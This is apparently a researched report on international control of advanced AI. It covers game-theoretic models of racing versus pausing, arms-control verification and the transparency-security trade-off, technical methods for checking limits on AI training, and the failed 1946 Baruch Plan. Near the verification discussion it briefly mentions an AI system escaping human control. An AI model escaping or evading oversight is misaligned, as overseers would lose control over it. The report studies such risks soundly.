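Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than try to build it alone. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they think an agreement could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect.

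The argument is strong against someone who believes in a decisive advantage but ignores its dangers. Its weakness is that Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs to illustrate a stag hunt and did not estimate them from evidence. A government that trusted its own scientists and institutions might value winning alone at 12, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The threat of attack is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

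Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational state could still decide to build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the technology if it builds it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision, even if some risk of Chinese cheating remained.

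### A worked example

Roussel and colleagues vary how bad a catastrophe would be and calculate what each state would do. This simplified version of their method uses illustrative numbers. Two equal states each choose to race or to pause for safety. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. A racing winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a pausing winner never does. A racer beats a pauser 90% of the time, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

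A state that races against one that pauses wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.765 − 0.135*C*. The same method gives the other three payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is below about 2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2 and 21.7, they are in a stag hunt, and each should pause only if it trusts the other enough. The trust needed falls quickly as *C* rises. Above 21.7, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

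| *C* | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Race |
| 3 | Pause if the rival is at least 67% likely to pause |
| 5 | Pause if the rival is at least 38% likely to pause |
| 10 | Pause if the rival is at least 14% likely to pause |
| 25 | Pause |

The upper threshold is high because pausing alone does little to prevent a catastrophe. If both states race, the risk is 15%. If one pauses, the other will probably win anyway, and the risk falls only to 13.5%. The state that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Even a government that greatly fears losing control of AI may therefore refuse to pause first.

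States are also more willing to pause when they have less to fear from losing. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shares its medicines and leaves other states alone, the thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 14.9.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues' full version has four variables. The first is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The third is the harm a catastrophe would cause. The fourth is what they call technological uncertainty, and the greater it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins. Different combinations of these variables produce four outcomes.

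| Outcome | What the states do | When it tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Catastrophe costs enough that neither wants to race alone |
| Preemption | Both race | Catastrophe costs less, especially if the states are nearly level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The lead is large and catastrophe costs less |

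Subversion cannot happen between equal states. By the paper's formulas, it can happen when uncertainty is low, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader should pause because it will probably win even at a careful pace, while the follower should race because cutting corners is its only real chance. An American official who feared that China would exploit a pause could be describing this situation, although a seven-month lead may not give the leader such good odds.

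When the states are equal and uncertainty is low, the formulas give a racer an 82% chance of beating a pauser and put the thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9. If the uncertainty doubles, the chance falls to 68% and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state is more willing to pause if it doubts that it would win by cutting corners.

The 15% risk is a rough guess that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

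The model's definition of a pause is a more serious difficulty. In its formulas one state always wins, even if both pause, so a pause is a safe delay before someone builds superintelligence. Under a lasting ban, neither state would win. If both states valued such a ban at 0.2, compared with 0.5 for mutual pausing in the worked example, the lower threshold would rise from about 2 to 4.2. A permanent ban is therefore harder to sustain than a pause, unless governments are satisfied with the status quo.

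### What pooled research changes

A joint laboratory would change several of these payoffs at once, and some of the changes would work against each other. The table shows the changes for the worked example.

| Assumption | Racing is better below | Pausing is better above |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| The loser always gets 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| The loser gets 0.3 only if both states kept the agreement | 0.9 | 21.7 |
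| The same, but a racer now beats a pauser 95% of the time | 1.1 | 50 |
| No shared prize, but racing carries a 5% risk | 7.9 | 75 |

Sharing the prize makes cooperation more attractive. But a state that leaves the joint laboratory and wins has little reason to share, which is the commitment problem again. If a state must keep the agreement to get its share, the lower threshold falls to 0.9, because a state that cheats loses its share. The upper threshold stays at 21.7, because a state that pauses while its rival races still gets nothing if it loses. Pooling therefore gives states more reason to keep the agreement, but it doesn't protect a state whose partner leaves.

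Breakout weakens that protection. If a member learns enough at the laboratory to raise its chance of beating a state that pauses from 90% to 95%, the upper threshold rises to 50. Even a government that believed a catastrophe would be 40 times as bad as a safe win is good would then race if it expected its partner to race.

A less obvious drawback of shared safety research is that it can make racing more tempting. If the laboratory discovers how to cut the risk from a race from 15% to 5%, any race that happens will be safer, but for values of *C* between 2 and 7.9, two states that could have trusted each other to pause would now race. Safety methods are still worth sharing, since a 5% risk is much better than a 15% one if states are going to race anyway. But sharing them cannot replace limits on how fast the laboratory's members build.

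### How far real governments fit the games

States act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the real one. A single sceptical government can start a race. In the basic example, suppose American leaders put *C* at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 10. The Americans race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer that both sides pause, but they race too once they expect the Americans to.

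Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the new AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office. Twenty leaders' call for control of frontier AI in September 2026 fits the trend, but neither the American nor the Chinese leader joined it.

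A government also contains many people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party facing an election every four years may put short-term success above the country's long-term safety. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices, but a company that won the race could keep much of the profit while the whole world shared the danger. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is another example, since a leader who expected to control superintelligence personally might want to race even if the country as a whole would be worse off.

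Finally, an agreement is harder to trust when it has more than two members. In a stag hunt, one hunter can spoil the hunt for everyone, so a state has to trust every member that could break out. If each partner is independently 95% likely to keep an agreement, a state with one partner can be 95% confident that it will hold. With five partners the figure is 77%, and with ten it is 60%, which is too low for a state that needs to be 67% confident. Roussel and colleagues also expect extra players to make a pause harder to sustain, but they think a two-state model is a fair simplification today because so few countries have the necessary chips and talent. A country with no large data centres could join or leave without much affecting the others' safety.

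## Why can checking compliance itself threaten a state's security?

A government that doubts a rival's promise to stop training frontier AI can ask to inspect the rival's data centres. The rival may refuse even if it means to keep the promise, because the inspectors would learn things that could help their government attack or overtake it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off, and think it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons.

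### Too little transparency or too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limits, yet they rarely do, and the usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. But a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, and thorough enough inspections remove the need for trust. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states don't allow such inspections more often.

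In their mathematical model, one state may build a weapon while another watches it. The watcher can respond to an expected build-up with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own. A deal that spares both sides these costs has to meet two requirements:

1. Transparency: the watcher must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
2. Security: inspections must not teach the watcher so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

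Here is a simplified version with illustrative numbers. In each period, a secret programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing the weapon. Having the weapon is worth 60 more to the cheat than what it would have if the deal collapsed, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The deal itself is worth 10 to the cheat, which loses this if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if the watcher detects it first. If the chance of detection is *τ*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *τ* reaches about 44%.

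The security requirement limits how thorough inspections can be. Suppose inspections that detect cheating more than 60% of the time reveal too much. The two states can then agree on a detection rate between 44% and 60%. But if the weapon were worth 90, the minimum rate would rise to 78%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both states. In the full model, a more valuable weapon also lowers the maximum rate. A government that expects more military advantage from AI will demand more thorough inspections.

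In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting the weapon. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot prevent an agreement. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what else it learns. This result assumes that the two states can bargain over how to divide the savings, and it may not apply to a government that dislikes international bodies on principle.

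Some deals need no inspections, because spies and satellites can see enough by themselves. Coe and Vaynman call these closed deals.

### Battleships, missiles and Saddam's palaces

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open. A foreign navy would hear about a new battleship from spies or newspapers long before it sailed.

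Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of what it was making. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how few weapons it had, a shortage that the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had known, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state may therefore want to hide its weaknesses from inspectors as much as its strengths.

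During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count without inspectors. One exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so inspectors had to check that both sides had destroyed them. In the first round of talks, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but officials later decided that the United States could not safely accept such inspections itself. In the second round, the American negotiators proposed inspecting only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

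Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they had to hide, concluding that their generals opposed inspections largely to conceal bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue more generally that governments can revise their view of how much secrecy they need. This is a good reason not to take every security objection to AI inspections at face value. A company or ministry could call its poor safeguards a state secret to avoid embarrassment.

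The trade-off may have done the most damage in Iraq. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had to check that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office. The inspectors had good reasons to visit both, since the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office protected him. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

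In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off between transparency and security. That is hard to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and American leaders might have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. The case does show that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

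The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the trade-off did not necessarily cause all that spending, since the rivals also had other reasons to arm.

### Why AI may be an especially hard case

The sensor in the INF proposal could work because banned missiles differed physically from permitted ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use this kind of difference to explain which dual-use technologies states manage to limit. They rate 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends partly on how quickly a state can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology can learn about many things the agreement does not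 cover.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few information problems | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, space weapons: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in the "dead zone" when controlling it would require intrusive inspections that states cannot safely allow. Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology is subject to an arms control treaty, and that treaty has serious verification problems.

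As space technology developed, it moved into the dead zone. In 1966, American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult to hide a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and American officials struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American space systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

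Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. An inspector could tell a military AI system from a civilian one only by examining its inner workings. Since armed forces and companies will use AI in so many products, such an inspection could expose weaknesses in many of them at once. They predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control AI. This is a forecast, though, because AI is not among the 24 technologies in their data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them.

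Their argument is strongest against an agreement that restricts only military AI. If an agreement limited every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not need to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar solution for the 1930s, when states could have banned all motor vehicles and relied on spies to catch violations. That ban would have greatly harmed civilians. A limit on training would be less drastic, but civilians would lose more from it as frontier AI became more useful. Integration would also remain a problem, because the data centres that inspectors visited would be running other military and commercial work.

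The two theories explain the American-Soviet missile limits of 1972 differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but could not easily tell the space programme from the military one. That became easier when military missiles moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on well-known launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better satellites will not help much with AI, because a sharper picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

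### What an inspector would see

An inspector could ask for several kinds of evidence about AI. Most of them would also tell a rival something useful.

| Evidence | What it could help to prove | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | That the state has no large hidden stock | Its total computing capacity and possible targets |
| Data-centre power use | Roughly how much the chips computed | How busy the site is, and when |
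| Training records | How the developer made a model | The developer's data and methods |
| Code and model weights | Whether a model breaks the rules | The research itself |
| Interviews with staff | Whether anyone knows of a secret project | Which experts a rival might recruit or threaten |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a list of data centres much less sensitive than a record of what the centres compute, because the record includes model weights and algorithms. A rival could still use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union ran a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

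Even a count of chips could be awkward for a government. If China has fewer than its rivals believe, it may prefer to leave them uncertain, as Britain did in the 1930s. If it has more, the count could expose purchases that violated American export controls.

Model weights are a particular problem because the evidence inspectors need is also the asset the state wants to protect. An inspector who copied the weights would have the model, whereas inspectors can examine a missile without taking it away.

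### Proving compliance without showing the secrets

One possible answer is to let a neutral body do the checking and report only whether each state has complied. Egel and Vaynman warn that the states would have to trust this body both to detect violations and to keep their secrets. After the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq, a government could reasonably doubt that its secrets would be kept.

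The technical alternative is to design the checks so that the inspectors never see the secrets. Baker and colleagues propose methods for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each government or company would first declare its data centres and what it had done with them. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
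3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
4. Are there any undeclared data centres?

A cheat would exploit whichever question the inspectors were worst at answering, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks that could back each other up. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached outside them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

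The first layer could use Confidential Computing, a chip security feature that lets several parties combine secret data for one agreed purpose. Suppose an agreement bans models that can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspectors supply an encrypted test. Both sides first examine the program that will run the test. The chip runs only that program and reports only whether the model passed. This keeps the model's weights secret from the inspectors and prevents the developer from seeing the questions and training the model to cheat.

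The two sides could also set up a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors provide and operate inside a room that the inspected state guards. The inspectors would know that nobody had tampered with the computers, and the guards would make sure that only short, agreed answers left the room.

Inspectors could use this cluster to repeat randomly chosen pieces of a training run and compare the results with the developer's records. If 5% of the pieces were false and inspectors repeated 60 of them, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false piece. A developer might still forge a record that passed the comparison, so inspectors would need further tests.

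To find undeclared work at a known site, inspectors could use attached devices to sample the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the electricity, inspectors would ask what had used the rest. Smaller violations could fall within the margin of error and go undetected. To find undeclared sites, inspectors could track a random sample of chips from factory to destruction, though they would have trouble tracing chips already sold.

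The devices used to check compliance can also be a security risk, because a power sensor could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve one simple, public design, oversee its manufacture and take random samples apart. Chips are much harder to check this way. American inspectors, for example, would have to trust security features in chips designed by a Chinese company.

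The layers of verification that rely on people depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a state that planned to cheat could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. It would need even fewer people if AI did more of the research.

### Restricting research ideas

A limit on large training runs may weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on this research. The paper's framework is an earlier draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, which aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

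Research is much easier to hide than large-scale training. Scher cites a 2025 estimate by Barnett that developers needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to create about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are meant for operations with thousands of chips, so they would mostly miss this research.

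Secret researchers would still have some difficulty using their discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need a lot of compute to find out which are worth keeping. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code in known data centres and look for methods developed after the ban began. A secret laboratory could then use a new method only on hidden chips. But to recognise a new method, the reviewers would need a catalogue of the earlier ones, including those that companies keep secret, and this catalogue would be an obvious target for spies.

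Scher lists 28 possible measures, including full-time auditors in AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers, international search warrants and sting operations. These would expose much more than a power meter does, and Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression. To limit the exposure, he suggests that AI review each company's code and tell human inspectors only about possible violations. The inspectors would then have to be sure that the AI was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it saw all the code.

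A ban might still greatly reduce research. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and that most would obey the law. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he admits this is speculative. If AI systems learn to do the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts. Scher therefore regards small, secret data centres as the hardest problem.

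### What is ready now

The table gives the state of the main methods, according to Baker and colleagues in July 2025 and Scher in June 2026.

| Method | State of development | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | A small, loyal team may keep its secret |
| Confidential Computing | Available on some chips and used in a pilot | Skilled attackers can probably break it |
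| Records signed by the chip | Limited version exists | Ensuring that the owner cannot omit a record |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Methods proposed, with problems unsolved | Detecting forged records |
| Power measurement | Needs suitable sensors and better analysis | Imprecise results |
| Sampling all data between chips | Needs redesigned hardware | The hardware is often part of the chip package |
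| Automated review for banned research | Could adapt existing code-review tools | Proving that the review covers everything |

In the pilot, the UK's AISI worked with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. This shows that the basic idea works between partners who want it to succeed. It would be much harder to make it work with a hostile government that has its own laboratories and physical control of the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's chip security technologies in 2024 alone.

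Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's physical design after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attached devices would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues think states could start with methods that rely on people and add chip-based ones over a longer period. Their summary lists the remaining research problems but gives no dates or total budget. Scher ranks his measures by priority and ease of use but also gives no dates or prices.

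### What can states check without inspectors?

Governments may already know enough about each other's AI programmes to sustain some agreements. The naval treaties worked without inspectors, and the largest AI data centres resemble battleships in that they are very expensive, costing billions of dollars, and need specialised equipment from many suppliers. Satellites can help find them, and intelligence agencies can look for chip purchases and the hiring of researchers. This kind of monitoring largely avoids the transparency-security trade-off because the monitored state does not have to open its laboratories.

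Partial assurance can be enough, as in the example at the start of this section, where a 44% chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. How much intelligence agencies can achieve depends on what an agreement limits. If it limits construction, they would have a good chance of noticing a giant new data centre that broke the limit. A limit on what data centres compute is more like the failed limits on air forces, because a site that serves ordinary customers could switch to a banned training run without looking any different from outside. A state could also spread the training across many smaller sites.

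Intelligence can also create false suspicions. In 2002, American agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq still had weapons programmes. They knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. If American or Chinese agencies reasoned the same way about secret data centres, they could destroy an agreement that both countries were keeping.

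An international body would also struggle because governments rarely want to share their intelligence with other states. Egel and Vaynman note that evidence from treaty monitoring is easier to share because it does not expose a country's spies or methods. States with weak intelligence services might have to rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. That could work while the two remained rivals, but it would give other members little protection if both decided to ignore the rules.

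Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should limit behaviour rather than capabilities. A rule against AI attacks on hospitals, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model, because the victims would notice a violation. But an outsider could not easily tell whether a human had approved a drone strike, which the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting might require. Other states could also respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a single cyber attack, but a late response would be little use against a system that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage or escaped human control.

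## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took charge of the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it tested its own bomb. The American experts behind the plan knew how much trouble inspectors cause for a state with secrets, so they proposed that the authority own the dangerous plants rather than only inspect them. The episode is therefore the closest historical precedent for an international monopoly such as MAGIC.

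The plan failed in large part because Stalin wanted his own bomb. But some of its American supporters did not much mind if it failed, and the order in which the United States and the Soviet Union would have made concessions favoured the United States.

### From Bohr's warning to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control while the bomb was still a secret project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing atomic matters with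 Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, gave similar advice in a memo to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the world's uranium. They suggested sharing the science with every country, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. They also thought too much secrecy could cause an arms race with the Soviet Union.

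Governments did little about international control until after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet government agreed to it in Moscow the following month. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the bargain behind that agreement. The Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages, so that they would not have to release secrets before safeguards existed. The Soviets wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Each side got its condition, though both conditions later caused trouble. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

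### Why the American experts preferred ownership to inspection

The secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. Acheson recruited a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public agency that built dams and supplied electricity. The board's most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the government published in March 1946.

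A state can make the explosive material for an atomic bomb by separating uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the ordinary kind, or by putting uranium in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium. Most of the steps are the same whether the state wants bombs or electricity.

A simple treaty would have let each country run its own atomic industry, banned bombs and sent inspectors to check. The consultants gave several reasons why this would not work:

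- Inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine to the finished product, and guess at each step what the operators meant to do with it.
- They would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, but few good scientists would want to work as policemen.
- A large number of foreign inspectors would cause friction, in the United States as much as anywhere else.
- Each country would suspect its rivals of planning to use their plants for bombs, and would be tempted to start a secret programme of its own.

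The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries, separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do the most advanced research, including on weapons, partly to attract good scientists and partly so that nobody else would discover a new route to the bomb first. Countries could still run power stations and small research reactors under licence.

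The main advantage of this arrangement was that nobody would have to judge a government's intentions. Under an ordinary treaty, inspectors would have to find out what a country's uranium was for, but if only the Authority could mine uranium, any mining by a country would itself be a violation, and other countries would learn of it years before there was a bomb. The consultants admitted that a government might hide a single plant, but thought no one could hide everything needed to get from the mine to the bomb.

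A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. To discourage this, the Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". Suppose five countries each had a plant of the same size and one of them seized its plant. The other four would know at once and could take over theirs, so the first country would gain little or no lead. Acheson and Conant described the plan mainly as a warning device. It would give other countries time to respond, but would not stop a determined government from building a bomb.

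The balance also had a drawback for the United States. It would have put plants for making bomb material in countries that had none, possibly including the Soviet Union, which in 1946 was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor. If the system had then broken down, the American lead would have been smaller than before.

The plan also relied on two technical assumptions that turned out to be wrong. One was that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make it useless for bombs but not for power. Other scientists soon criticised this idea, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the wartime bomb. Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown that it worked in practice. The other assumption was that uranium was rare enough for one body to control, but by the 1950s it had proved much more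 common, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. So even if every government had accepted the Authority, it might not have kept control for long.

The report did not discuss how to punish violators. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, says this omission was deliberate, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and brought in his own advisers, mostly bankers. The report's consultants declined to work under him.

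Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but weakened its control of mining, after mining executives complained to him about international ownership. He also added punishments for violations such as possessing a bomb, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. A simple majority would decide instead, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

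The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a counterproposal to ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority supervises national or private mines | Stay in national hands |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Stay in national hands, but may not make bombs |
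| Checks on compliance | Limited inspection, since the Authority runs the riskiest work | More inspection, with free access for inspectors | A committee would study the question |
| Punishment | Not discussed | Swift and certain | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Destroyed once control works | Destroyed within three months |

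Baruch made the veto his main issue, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that it would have mattered little in a crisis. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that. The Soviet Union had more reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN and, without the veto, could have obtained its approval for an attack on the Soviet Union. Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

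In July Gromyko said his government could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. A committee of scientists reported in the autumn that it saw no technical reason why control could not work. Most of the information available to the committee had come from the United States. The Soviet representative called the conclusion hypothetical because he considered this information incomplete.

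At the end of December, the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a rejection, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

The talks continued for almost three more years. The Soviet Union voted against the commission's second report in 1947, and in 1948 the commission admitted that it was making no progress. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

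### Who would have to go first?

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets long before the United States gave up its bombs. The first step was a survey of uranium deposits, which would have shown where Soviet mines were and how much ore they had. The United States would destroy its stockpile only after the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the time between these two steps.

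Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar criticism from inside the American government. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left after the first stages having learned a lot and given up little.

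The plan was a bad bargain for Stalin because the Soviet Union would have given up its secrets irreversibly at the start, while the American bombs would have disappeared only if every stage succeeded. Suppose there were three stages, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance of completing all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

This order predated Baruch. Bush had proposed stages in November 1945, and Acheson's committee made the consultants add a section about them to their report. The consultants were reluctant because they thought it would signal distrust. Bush argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the larger Soviet army, so giving up the bomb in a single step would make the Soviet Union the stronger military power. By April 1946, the US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, while the Soviet army kept 175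 divisions after its own demobilisation.

Gromyko's sequence would have shifted the risk to the United States. It would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, probably before anyone had agreed how to inspect Soviet laboratories, and to trust Stalin's word while his army was the strongest in Europe.

Smaller steps might have helped, but they were hard to design. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. It could not have traded them a few at a time without revealing the size of its stockpile, one of its most closely guarded secrets. The Soviet Union could not have let inspectors count its mines without giving American planners a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring system could have satisfied both governments.

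### Stalin's reasons

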